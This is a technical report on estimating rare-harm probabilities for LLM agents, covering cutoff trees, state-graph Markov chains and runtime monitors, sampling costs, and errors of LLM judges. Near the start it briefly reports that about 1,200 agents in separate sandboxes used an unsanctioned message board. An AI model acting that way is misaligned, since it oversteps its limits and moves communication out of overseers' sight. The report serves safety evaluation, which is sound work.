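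The SWE-agent records are consistent with the formula. A state graph built from the first 240 runs accounted for about 99% of the steps in new runs, but rare command patterns kept adding labels. These are only the labels that a program extracted from existing records, and an agent can also do something that no category anticipates. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. A tree for one isolated agent would have left out this channel.

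### A cutoff of 1 in 100 million

Suppose the list is complete. The agent has ten tools, their arguments don't matter, the tools always reply in the same way, and every run lasts 60 steps. The analyst stops any branch whose probability falls below 10⁻⁸.

If the ten tools are equally likely, there are 100 million branches after eight steps, each with a probability of 10⁻⁸. At step nine, every branch falls below the cutoff, so the truncated probability is 100% and no run reaches its end.

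The agent that picks its favourite action with probability 0.9 does better. A departure is any one of the nine other actions, each with a probability of 0.1/9, or about 1.1%. A run with d departures has a probability of 0.9⁶⁰⁻ᵈ × (0.1/9)ᵈ, and there are 9ᵈ such runs for each way of placing the d departures among the 60 steps.

| Departures | Probability of each run | Number of runs | Combined probability |
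|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 540 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 143,370 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 24,946,380 | 8.4% |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 16.9% |

The cutoff keeps paths with at most two departures. There are 1 + 540 + 143,370 = 143,911 of these, and together they hold about 5.3% of the probability. The other 94.7% is truncated. If none of the surviving paths ends in harm, the bound from the previous section, D ≤ p ≤ D + T, shows only that p is between 0 and 0.947. By comparison, 143,911 independent runs without any harm would put p below about 2 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

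Scaling up the completed paths would be no safer here than in a reactor tree, because they include only the runs in which the agent made its usual choice at least 58 times out of 60.

Lowering the cutoff recovers probability slowly and adds a huge number of paths. At 10⁻⁹, the tree keeps runs with three departures, which brings the total to 25 million completed paths holding 13.7% of the probability. Keeping more than half of the probability requires a cutoff of about 10⁻¹⁵ and 27 trillion paths.

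The tree computes shared history only once, so the 143,911 surviving paths take 2.9 million steps instead of the 8.6 million they would take as separate runs. But a branch that eventually falls below the cutoff may run for a long time first. Branches with three departures can last until step 50, and there are so many of them that the whole calculation takes about 170 million steps. An analyst could make nearly three million complete runs with that many steps.

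These long branches have some value if the harm happens early. Branches above the cutoff still hold 87% of the probability after 20 steps and 42% after 40. So the tree would include most of the harm in the first third of a run but miss most of the harm near the end.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that any method that starts from an empty tree and queries the model about one unfinished sequence at a time must query it about every unfinished sequence above the cutoff. Always extending the most probable sequence next achieves this minimum, so a better search order can't reduce the number of queries further. Reducing it requires having fewer unfinished sequences above the cutoff, through shorter runs or more predictable choices.

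### A tree with a cutoff on real model output

BEAVER, a program that Wadhwa and colleagues built on this rule, bounds the probability that a single model response is acceptable. It builds a tree of tokens, extends the most probable unfinished response, and automatically checks each completed one. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that have passed. The upper bound adds the probability still unresolved, which corresponds to the truncated probability in a reactor tree.

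In one test, Wadhwa and colleagues asked five models to continue text under system prompts designed to provoke toxic output. The test used 300 prompts and limited responses to 32 tokens. BEAVER stopped when no unresolved sequence had a probability above 0.001, or after 2,500 queries to the model. Averaged over the prompts, BEAVER's bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response were 0.022 and 0.237 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.004 and 0.394 for Qwen2.5-14B. For all five models, the lower and upper bounds were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart.

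Part of the gap may arise because BEAVER keeps only the most probable options at each token, stopping when they cover 99% of the probability or when it has 500. It adds the probability of the rest to the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid. But a loss of 1% per token can compound to 27% over 32 tokens, just as the "anything else" branch grew over 60 steps.

The gap was small enough to judge whether a prompt leads to a toxic response more than 10% of the time. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling method, with 4.4 times fewer queries. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many, with 1.5 times fewer queries.

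The sampling method in this comparison added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn, so a repeated response contributed nothing, and it could certify a prompt only when the total crossed the threshold. That gives a guarantee free of sampling error, but ordinary counting needs far fewer samples to give strong evidence. The limit of 2,500 queries allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of those are toxic, we can rule out a true rate below 10% with great confidence. BEAVER's advantage is therefore certainty, and the comparison doesn't show that trees beat counting.

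Success at a 10% threshold doesn't carry over to rare harm in an agent, because a gap of 0.2 is useless when p might be 1 in 100,000. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search explodes as responses get longer. BEAVER also needs the model's probability for every next token, so it can be used only on models with public weights or by developers testing their own models.

### Agents that a cutoff suits

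A cutoff works when a run is short and each choice is nearly certain. The table applies a 10⁻⁸ cutoff to four versions of the ten-tool agent that differ in run length and in the probability of the most likely tool. It assumes that no surviving path ends in harm, so the truncated probability is the tree's upper bound on p. The last column gives the approximate 95% confidence bound from the same number of independent runs without harm.

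| Steps | Favourite tool | Surviving paths | Truncated probability | Bound from as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 143,911 | 0.947 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 91,216 | 0.013 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 60 | 0.999 | 143,911 | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 3,736 | 1 in 10 million | 8 in 10,000 |

With the run shortened to ten steps, the 90% agent's truncated probability is 1.3%, which is still hundreds of times looser than the bound from sampling. Making the choices more predictable helps more. At 99.9%, even a 60-step tree roughly matches sampling, and it takes about a third as many steps because no branch with three departures survives the cutoff. At 99.9% and ten steps, the tree's bound is thousands of times tighter than sampling's. It also has no sampling error, as long as the branch probabilities are right.

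An agent that reads a support ticket and sends it to one of ten queues could fit this description. It makes one or two choices from a fixed menu, and most tickets have an obvious destination. The analyst could read each choice's probability from the model's output, as in *mini-psych-agent*, and list every outcome above the cutoff. A coding agent like those in the SWE-agent records would not fit, even if the analyst ignored its arguments, because its steps are about as unpredictable as those of the 90% agent.

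Yagubyan's agents look more promising, since they made only a few tool calls and often repeated them in the same order. But a handful of runs is too few to establish the certainty a cutoff requires. An agent that makes its usual choice 99% of the time at each step will produce ten identical three-step runs about three times in four. To distinguish it from an agent that makes its usual choice 99.9% of the time, the analyst needs either the model's own probabilities or far more than ten runs.

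## Merge actions into a finite set of states

The trees in the previous section grew so fast because every history had its own branch. An agent that searches, edits a file and searches again is on a different branch from one that has searched only once, even if both are about to run the same test. State merging treats many histories as one state. Branches then rejoin, repeated actions become loops, and the tree becomes a graph that stays the same size however long the run lasts.

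Agents seem well suited to merging because they use few kinds of action. A coding agent may write thousands of different commands, but nearly all of them search, read, edit or execute something. If 25 states are enough to describe its behaviour, the analyst can replace 10⁶⁰ possible sequences with 25 equations. But two histories merged into the same state may have very different chances of ending in harm.

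### From records to a graph

Cho and colleagues build such graphs from the records of finished runs. A program first reduces each message to a label. If the message calls a tool, the label is the tool's name. Otherwise, the program looks for a tagged action or the type of command in a code block. If it finds neither, it labels the message with only the sender and the content type.

The program then arranges the runs in a prefix tree, in which two runs share a path until their labels differ. Next, it merges all points in the tree with the same last label. Finally, it removes any transition that occurs only once in all the records, unless that transition is the only way out of its state.

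For a run labelled user, search, edit, search, execute, the prefix tree has two points for "search", one after the user's message and one after the edit. Merging combines them into one state, so the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop. The graph therefore covers a new run that goes round the loop five times, even if no recorded run did. The finished graph always has one state for each label plus a starting state.

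Cho and colleagues did this for twelve public sets of records. The sets needed between 6 and 42 labels each, which produced graphs of 7 to 43 states. Each graph took between 1 and 110 milliseconds to build. The table shows seven of the twelve.

| Records | Runs | Labels | States | Replay fitness | Failure ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey, mobile apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 1.000 | – |
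| SWE-smith, software repair | 500 | 9 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.703 |
| ATBench, agent safety | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| SWE-agent, software repair | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
| WebArena, web tasks | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| OSWorld, desktop tasks | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 0.997 | 0.774 |
| tau2-bench, telecom support | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

Although about 82% of the SWE-agent runs followed a sequence of labels that no other run followed, 25 states cover almost every step. In the customer-service records, a single graph fitted the runs of four different language models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the graph more than the model does. If so, an analyst could keep the same graph when a developer changes the model and update only the probabilities.

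### What the scores measure

Replay fitness is the average share of a run's steps that the graph allows, measured on runs that the program did not use to build the graph. A high value is easy to get. The SWE-agent graph scores 1.000 with only two labels, one for each sender. A graph with a single state that allows every step also scores 1.000, and one of the older algorithms in the comparison produced such a graph.

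Cho and colleagues therefore tested the graphs on random sequences of labels and on real runs in shuffled order. The graphs rejected all of the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs, so they capture the order in which agents act. But they may still put a harmless command and a disastrous one in the same state, which neither test would detect.

The last column of the table measures how well the graph helps to predict failure. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on features of each state, such as how often a run visits it, how long its messages are and how often they contain errors. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (GUI-Odyssey has no score because its last label gives away the outcome.)

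The result on ATBench is the most relevant to harm, since its runs are labeled safe or unsafe. But about half of its runs are unsafe, and 84% of the SWE-agent runs fail, so the classifier had many examples of the outcome it was meant to detect. A ranking also doesn't give a probability, because dividing every risk score by a thousand would leave the ranking unchanged but change any estimate of p made from the scores.

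Much of the predictive power on SWE-agent comes from details that the graph's transitions leave out. Cho and colleagues got a ranking score of 0.626 when they scored runs only by how likely their transitions were among successes and among failures, and 0.813 when they used the features of each state. On SWE-smith the two scores were about equal, at 0.711 and 0.718. This matters for estimating p because a calculation on the graph normally uses only the transitions.

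### Turning the graph into a probability

To calculate the probability of harm, the analyst must assign a probability to every arrow. The usual model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) fits such a chain to an agent's records and uses it to warn of danger in advance.

An expert writes a safety rule by hand, and the facts in that rule define the states. In one example, a household agent that has left the stove on may stay out of the kitchen for at most 10 minutes. Three yes-or-no facts matter: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether its absence has exceeded the limit. Each possible combination of answers is a state, and the model leaves out everything else the agent does.

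A program then counts the moves between states. In the example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen lead to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. Some possible moves may be missing from the records, so Wang and colleagues normally add one to the count of every move that the expert has not ruled out:

P(next state | state) = (recorded moves + 1) / (recorded visits + number of possible moves)

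From these probabilities, a standard program computes the chance that the agent never reaches the unsafe state. The calculation follows the same rule as the one for g in the previous section, with states in place of prefixes:

g(state) = sum over next states of P(next state | state) × g(next state)

Here g is 1 for the harmful end state and 0 for a safe one. This version has one equation per state, whereas the sum over prefixes had too many terms for any computer to handle.

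Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent has two working states, "inspect" and "change", and starts by inspecting. After an inspection, it inspects again with probability 60%, makes a change with probability 30% and finishes with probability 10%. After a change, it goes back to inspecting with probability 50%, makes another change with probability 29.9%, finishes safely with probability 20% and causes harm with probability 0.1%. The equations are

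g(inspect) = 0.6 × g(inspect) + 0.3 × g(change)

g(change) = 0.5 × g(inspect) + 0.299 × g(change) + 0.001

The solution is g(inspect) = 0.23% and g(change) = 0.31%. Since the run starts with an inspection, p is 0.23%. The two equations cover runs that repeat the loop any number of times.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this mathematics to agents' success rates, with states that a clustering algorithm finds from features such as the type of tool and whether a call is a retry. The paper uses the matrix form of the solution:

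probability of an end state = s × (I − Q)⁻¹ × R

Q contains the probabilities of moving between working states, R contains the probabilities of moving from each working state to the end state, and s marks the starting state. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of visits to each working state. The invented agent visits "change" 2.3 times per run on average and causes harm on 0.1% of those visits, which again gives a 0.23% chance of harm per run.

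Analysts can use the same chain to answer other questions without new runs. If the invented agent had to stop after five steps, its chance of harm would be 0.10%. If a new prompt halved the probability of moving from "inspect" to "change", from 30% to 15%, and the agent inspected again instead, p would fall only to 0.15%, because the agent would spend longer inspecting and get more opportunities to make a change. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using such calculations to choose which changes to test with a new set of runs.

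Wang and colleagues use the chain as a monitor. When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, the program adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the run. On household tasks in a simulator, a GPT-4o-mini agent acted unsafely in 40.6% of cases without the monitor and in 14.1% with warnings. The share of tasks it completed also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%. This is good evidence that the warnings help, but weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because a monitor works as long as risky states score worse than safe ones.

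### What a chain adds to a count

In 10,000 runs, the invented agent would visit "change" about 23,000 times, and about 23 of those visits would end in harm. That is 23 harmful runs in 10,000, or 0.23%, which matches the chain's answer.

Any chain that an analyst fits to complete runs with raw frequencies gives a probability of harm equal to the share of harmful runs in the records, whether it has one state, 25 or 1,000. Every visit to a state begins with an arrival or the start of a run and ends with a departure or an end state, so the recorded counts balance and the chain reproduces the average number of visits to each state per run. Multiplying that average by the recorded share of the state's visits that end in harm gives the number of harmful endings from that state per run. Adding these up over all states gives the recorded share of harmful runs.

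So merging doesn't make the overall estimate more precise. If none of the 10,000 runs ended in harm, a chain with raw frequencies gives a p of zero, and the upper bound is still about 3 in 10,000, the same as from counting. Agreement between the chain's total and the observed total also doesn't show that the states are good ones, because even a bad choice of states produces it.

A chain is useful for estimating the probability of a sequence whose steps are each more common than the whole sequence. In 10,000 runs, the agent that tidies up a test database might connect to the live one by mistake 200 times and issue a delete command in 10 of those runs, and the human reviewer might wrongly approve one. One approval is too few for a good estimate. Suppose, though, that the reviewer saw 3,000 faulty commands in all and approved 300 of them. If the analyst merges all faulty commands into one state,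 the approval rate is a well-measured 10%. The estimate of p is still 1 in 10,000, but it is now based on ten delete commands instead of one approval, which cuts the relative standard error from about 100% to about 32%.

That gain depends on the reviewer making mistakes equally often with both databases. A reviewer who checks live commands more carefully might approve only 1% of them, which would make p ten times lower than the estimate. Merging requires fewer runs because it uses data from other histories, so its estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that those histories are alike.

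### Transitions too rare to appear

The rule that drops transitions seen only once is reasonable for a graph meant to describe typical behaviour, but it can remove the transition that leads to a rare harm. If one of 2,000 runs deletes a live database, counting runs gives an estimate of 1 in 2,000, while the graph without that transition may give zero.

The loss would barely lower replay fitness. If 1 run in 100,000 contains the missing transition halfway through, and replay of that run stops there, the average fitness over all runs falls by only 5 in a million. A transition this rare would probably be absent from the graph anyway. The SWE-agent graph uses 1,600 runs, so the chance of recording such a transition at all would be 1.6%, and the chance of recording it twice would be about 1 in 8,000.

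The formula that gave 693 runs for transitions with a probability of 1% gives about 6.9 million for transitions with a probability of one in a million. The finished graph needs even more, because the formula gives the runs needed to see every transition at least once, and the program drops transitions that occur only once. If a transition happens at most once per run, seeing all 51 at least twice takes about 930 runs at 1% and 9.3 million at one in a million.

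Adding one to every count, as Wang and colleagues do, creates the opposite error. If harm is possible from a state but has never occurred, the added one counts as a harmful event that never happened. After N runs, each such state adds roughly 1/N to the chain's estimate of p, whatever the agent is like. With the 30 runs per task that Wang and colleagues used, this would be about 3%. If the true p is 1 in 100,000, that is several thousand times too high.

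Wang and colleagues calculate that each household task would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the truth. They acknowledge that their 30 runs fall short of this and present them as a test of whether the method gives useful warnings under realistic limits. But an error of 0.1 is 10,000 times larger than a p of 1 in 100,000, so even an estimate that met the guarantee would be far too imprecise to measure harm that rare.

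Their tests on a driving simulator come closest to the problem of rare transitions. The driving software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The car stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some moves between states had probabilities below 1 in 100,000. In such a chain, small errors in the transition probabilities can grow enormously in the final answer. Wang and colleagues put the growth factor at 10 million to 100 million, compared with 1 to 481 for the household tasks, and the required number of samples rises with the square of that factor. For driving, they dropped the added ones and used raw frequencies, which need only 185 to 1,016 runs but carry a weaker guarantee. Raw frequencies also give every unrecorded move a probability of zero.

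### Labels that hide the harmful detail

More runs would not help if the labels leave out what makes an action harmful. Cho and colleagues sorted the 175 different commands in the SWE-agent records into seven groups, then added the type of message. A command that deletes a temporary file and one that deletes a customer's data can get the same label, because they differ in the argument. A million runs would give the analyst a very precise probability for the label "execute" but would not show which file the agent deleted.

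With the method of Wang and colleagues, an expert could include the missing fact by adding a yes-or-no question, such as whether the command's target lies outside the project folder. Each extra question can double the number of states, so the expert has to know in advance which facts matter. Wang and colleagues warn that their statistical guarantee covers errors from limited data but not a poor choice of states.

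Cho and colleagues tested ProbGuard without such knowledge. They rebuilt it for five of their sets of records, using the labels themselves as states because nobody had written safety questions for those records. They kept the best of 20 configurations for each set. The ranking scores for failure were between 0.525 and 0.723, compared with 0.703 to 0.941 for their own classifier. They acknowledge that ProbGuard depends on the expert's questions for its strength, so the comparison mainly shows how much worse a chain performs when its states are unrelated to the danger.

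### When the steps depend on each other

A label can also omit something that happened earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent connects to a live database in 200 of 10,000 runs and to a test database in the rest. In every run it then lists the tables, and in 500 runs the next command deletes one. The probability of a live connection is 2%, and that of a delete command after a listing is 5%. Both are correct averages over all runs, and multiplying them gives 0.1%, or 10 runs in which the agent deletes a table from the live database.

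The true number could be anything from 0 to 200. If the agent always recognises the names of live tables and stops, none of the 500 delete commands touches a live database. If the same misreading of the task causes both the wrong connection and the deletion, all 200 live connections may end in a deletion. A graph that merges by last label has the same state, "list tables", after either connection, so it doesn't record whether the database is live, and the next step depends on that. Its total can therefore be wrong even if the probabilities for individual steps are well calibrated.

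*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests to detect such problems. One compares the number of steps that successful runs take with the number that the chain predicts, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The other asks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters:

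ΔAIC = −2 × (gain in log-likelihood) + 2 × (number of extra parameters)

If ΔAIC is negative, the improvement outweighs the penalty, and the one-step chain fails. The paper reports both tests on 15 sets of artificial runs from a process with two-step memory. The AIC test rejected the one-step chain for all 15 sets, while the step-count test rejected it for none. The combined procedure accepted all 30 sets generated from a true one-step chain. A chain that predicts the length of runs well may therefore still be wrong about the order of their steps.

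The rest of the paper's evidence is also artificial. In its main test, it generated 400 runs from a Markov chain for each of seven agent designs, fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the other half. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. The paper states that this result does not prove that real agents' runs are Markov.

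In real records, the next state often seems to depend on more than the current one. Cho and colleagues compared a one-step chain with a predictor that also uses up to five previous labels, testing both on runs that were not used to fit them. The longer history reduced the average prediction error from 1.07 to 0.74 bits per step for SWE-agent and from 0.64 to 0.46 for SWE-smith, but gave no improvement for ATBench. Some of this dependence may come from pooling many tasks, since earlier labels give clues about which task the agent has. It might be weaker within a single task.

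The analyst can add relevant history back to the states. Wang and colleagues do this for traffic rules with deadlines, such as one that requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles of a green light. They add a countdown that starts when the light changes and stops when the car moves. The countdown has 103 possible values, so the combined model can have up to 103 times as many states. For the database agent, a yes-or-no flag for a live connection would be enough. Adding a flag for everything that might matter would eventually give each history its own state, as in the original tree.

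### Checks that reveal a bad merge

The analyst should start with the share of harmful runs in the records. A chain with unaltered frequencies must reproduce that share, so any difference shows how much smoothing or dropping transitions has changed the estimate. If the records contain no harm, the whole estimate comes from added transitions or from combining parts of different runs, and the analyst should report which.

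To check whether the labels are too coarse, the analyst can split the suspect ones and repeat the calculation, as a reactor analyst halves the bin widths. For example, "execute" could become "execute inside the project folder" and "execute outside it". If p for a combined sequence changes by more than its statistical error, the old label was too coarse. If it doesn't, that is evidence only that this particular split was unnecessary, and the label may still hide other differences that affect p.

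The AIC test can detect memory in common steps, as can comparing predictions of new runs with and without a longer history. Neither is likely to detect memory that affects only a few runs, so it helps to test a more frequent part of the path that leads to harm. The analyst could fit the chain to half of the runs, predict how often the agent connects to the live database and then sends any command that changes data, and count how often this happens in the other half. If the chain predicts 20 cases and the count is 90, multiplying transition probabilities further along that path will give a wrong answer.

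The most direct check is to take two histories that share a state, continue the agent many times from each, and compare what happens next. Harm will usually be too rare to compare, so the analyst needs to compare how often an earlier event occurs, such as a delete command. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate with the usual 80% power takes about 430 continuations from each history. A clear difference means the two histories need separate states, at least in that part of the graph.

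## Run the agent many times and count harmful runs

An analyst can estimate the probability of harm without building a tree or a graph. In plain sampling, the analyst runs the unchanged agent N times and divides the number of runs that end in harm by N. This requires a test environment that the analyst can reset before each run and a reliable way to recognise harm, but no list of actions or states. The main drawback is that it takes many runs when harm is rare.

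### The estimate and its error

Let X be 1 for a run that ends in harm and 0 for any other run. The estimate of p is the average of the N values:

estimate = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N) / N

Each X equals 1 with probability p, so its mean is p and its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N². This gives

variance of the estimate = N × p(1 − p) / N² = p(1 − p) / N

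The standard error is the square root of the variance. Dividing it by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (N × p)) ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

N × p is the expected number of harmful runs, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many harmful runs the analyst collects. A hundred harmful runs give a relative error of 10%, and four give 50%.

Neither formula contains the number of possible actions or the length of a run, so the ten-tool agent with 10⁶⁰ possible sequences needs as many runs as a one-step agent with the same p. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, a text on estimating how likely structures such as bridges are to fail, say the method's main strength is that its accuracy does not depend on the number of uncertain quantities or on the shape of the region where failures occur. It therefore doesn't matter where in the tree the harmful runs lie.

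The formulas assume that the runs are independent. If one run leaves files that the next run reads, or if agents exchange messages as the 1,200 OpenAI agents did, harmful runs may come in clusters, and the true error will be larger than the formulas give.

### When no run ends in harm

If harm is rare enough, all N runs will probably be harmless and the estimate will be zero. The standard error calculated from that estimate is also zero, which is clearly wrong. The analyst can instead find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The probability that N independent runs all avoid harm is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives

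N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / N

If p were above this bound, the analyst would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful run. The earlier comparisons between trees and sampling used this 95% bound. The 99% bound is 4.6/N. One harmful run among the N raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/N.

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same bound. Beck and Zuev treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then update on the results. After N clean runs, the probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)ᴺ⁺¹, which differs from the expression above by one run.

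The 3/N bound assumes that the analyst chose N in advance. Checking the results after each batch and stopping when they look good raises the chance of error above 5%. For continuous monitoring, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the analyst checks the results.

### What the runs cost

Rearranging the relative error gives the number of runs for a target error δ:

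N = 1 / (p × δ²)

For p = 1 in 100,000 and δ = 10%, N is ten million, and about 100 of those runs will end in harm.

To estimate the cost, suppose that each run takes 60 steps, every step costs the same, and the analyst pays list prices and nothing for the test environment or for checking the results. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of real usage data, covering about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A step cost $0.11 on average. Steps cost less in two benchmarks, *ReproBench* (2026), where agents reproduce software vulnerabilities, and *4DCodeBench* (2026), where agents write code that recreates moving scenes.

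| Source of the price | Cost per step | 60-step run | Ten million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, developers' sessions | $0.11 | $6.60 | $66 million |
| *4DCodeBench*, proprietary models | $0.066 | $3.95 | $40 million |
| *ReproBench*, mixed models | $0.019 | $1.11 | $11 million |
| *4DCodeBench*, open-weight models | $0.008 | $0.49 | $5 million |

The top figure is probably too high for a test that starts with an empty history. In the developers' sessions, where the median history was about 119,000 tokens, re-reading it at every step made up 59.5% of the cost. The *ReproBench* figure is too low for a paying customer, because the average includes two models that their providers offered for free. Multiplying up from a shorter run also gives too low a figure, because the history grows and makes later steps more expensive than early ones.

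A budget depends on the average cost per run, which a few long runs can raise a lot. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session cost $0.61 and the average session cost $9.70. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the tasks that use the most tokens also vary most from run to run, so a pilot on a few cheap tasks could badly underestimate the total cost.

Repeated runs also take time. The 369 runs in *ReproBench* took 88.9 hours, or about 14 minutes each. At that pace, ten million runs would take 2.4 million hours, or 100 days with 1,000 agents working in parallel.

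Showing that p is below a limit takes fewer runs than measuring p. If 300,000 runs produce no harm, an analyst can put p below 1 in 100,000. At $6.60 a run, that costs about $2 million. But the agent has to be considerably safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If p is exactly 1 in 100,000, the analyst should expect three harmful runs and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. If p is 1 in a million, that chance is 74%.

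### What a count leaves out

Plain sampling may produce no examples of the harm. At p = 1 in 100,000, an analyst who does 100,000 runs can expect one harmful run, but there is a 37% chance of none. Engineers would then have no harmful run to study or to test a safeguard on. Yang and colleagues point out that it is also hard to train a model to recognise dangerous prefixes when the data contain almost no harmful runs.

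A few harmful runs give little information about which step mattered. In 10,000 runs, the hypothetical agent that sometimes connects to a live database by mistake would cause harm only about three times, too few to show whether the delete command or the maintenance script is more dangerous.

The estimate also covers only the tasks and environment in the sample. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is dangerous, with a 1% chance of harm per run, and the rest are safe. The average p is then 1 in 100,000. If an analyst picks 100 tasks at random and runs each 100,000 times, there is a 90% chance that none of the tasks is dangerous and all ten million runs are harmless. One run on each of ten million randomly chosen tasks would produce about 100 harmful runs. To estimate an average over tasks, it is better to run new tasks than to repeat the same ones, provided the tasks come from the same mix the agent will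 meet in use.

### Errors in recognising harm

Nobody can read ten million runs, so a program or another language model has to decide which ones were harmful. Such a judge makes two kinds of error. Let r be the share of harmful runs that it flags and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes how a content platform estimates the share of views that go to prohibited material, gives the rate that such a judge reports:

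reported rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that r is 90%, f is 0.1% and p is 1 in 100,000. Among ten million runs, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless runs. The reported rate is therefore 0.101%, roughly 100 times p, and more runs would make this estimate more precise but no closer to p. The reported rate would be 0.1% even if the agent never caused harm, so the false-positive rate sets a floor on the reported rate.

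Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction requires a very accurate value of f. If the analyst knows f only to within 10% of its value, the corrected estimate is uncertain by about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times p. To reduce this uncertainty to 10% of p, a human would have to check about a billion harmless runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely separates harmful from harmless cases, because r − f is then close to zero.

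People can instead read every flagged run. At ten minutes each, the 10,090 flagged runs in the example would take about 1,700 hours, which is small next to the cost of the runs themselves. This removes the false alarms but not the missed harm. If the judge flags nothing, the analyst can only bound r × p, so the bound on p becomes

p ≈ 3 / (r × N)

*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of customer-transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns. At r = 0.2, the bound is 15/N, five times the bound for a perfect judge. If r is unknown, a report of zero harm gives no bound.

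Measuring r requires confirmed harmful runs, and plain sampling produces few of them. The analyst could write some by hand, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads and do not generally carry over from one agent to another. In a test of chat models, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), one author checked 200 of an automated judge's decisions. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged about 17 of the 104 responses the author considered acceptable, or 16%. Yet in the full test it flagged only 0.63% of all responses from one model, so its false-positive rate on that model's ordinary responses can't be much above 0.6%. The 200 responses were evidently harder to judge than average.

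Some harms can be detected without this kind of judge. For example, a program can compare a database before and after each run and detect a missing table with almost no errors. This is a strong reason to define harm as a change in the environment wherever possible.

### Which tasks deserve more runs

Broadwater and Broadwater looked for requests that occasionally produce a harmful response. They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two chat models, first five times each and then 150 times each in a separate test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both tests (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the first test, 790 produced at least one in the second.

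They then tried to predict those 790. They trained a classifier on the five-attempt results to recognize the kinds of text that tended to fail, and used it to rank the prompts that had no failures so far. Testing the top 10% of the ranking would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures in Qwen and 18.7% in the second model, Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for random choice. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to known failures, did nearly as well for Qwen.

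The result for Gemma may partly reflect errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 4,000 harmless responses, 3.7% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 attempts, which is close to Gemma's hidden-failure rate of 3.8%. Purely random errors would not have made the ranking work, but errors concentrated on certain subjects could have. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low rank does not prove that a prompt is safe. Broadwater and Broadwater tested only single responses to prompts and did not test agents.

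Giving risky tasks extra runs biases a simple count upwards. The analyst can correct this by estimating each group of tasks separately and weighting it by its share of real use:

p = sum over groups of (share of use × harmful fraction in the group)

When harm is rare, the error is smallest if each group of tasks gets runs in proportion to its share of use times the square root of its probability of harm. Suppose that 1% of tasks have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm and the other 99% have a 1 in a million chance. The average probability of harm is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and plain sampling needs 9.1 million runs for a 10% error. If the risky 1% of tasks gets 24% of the runs, 1.4 million runs are enough for the same error.

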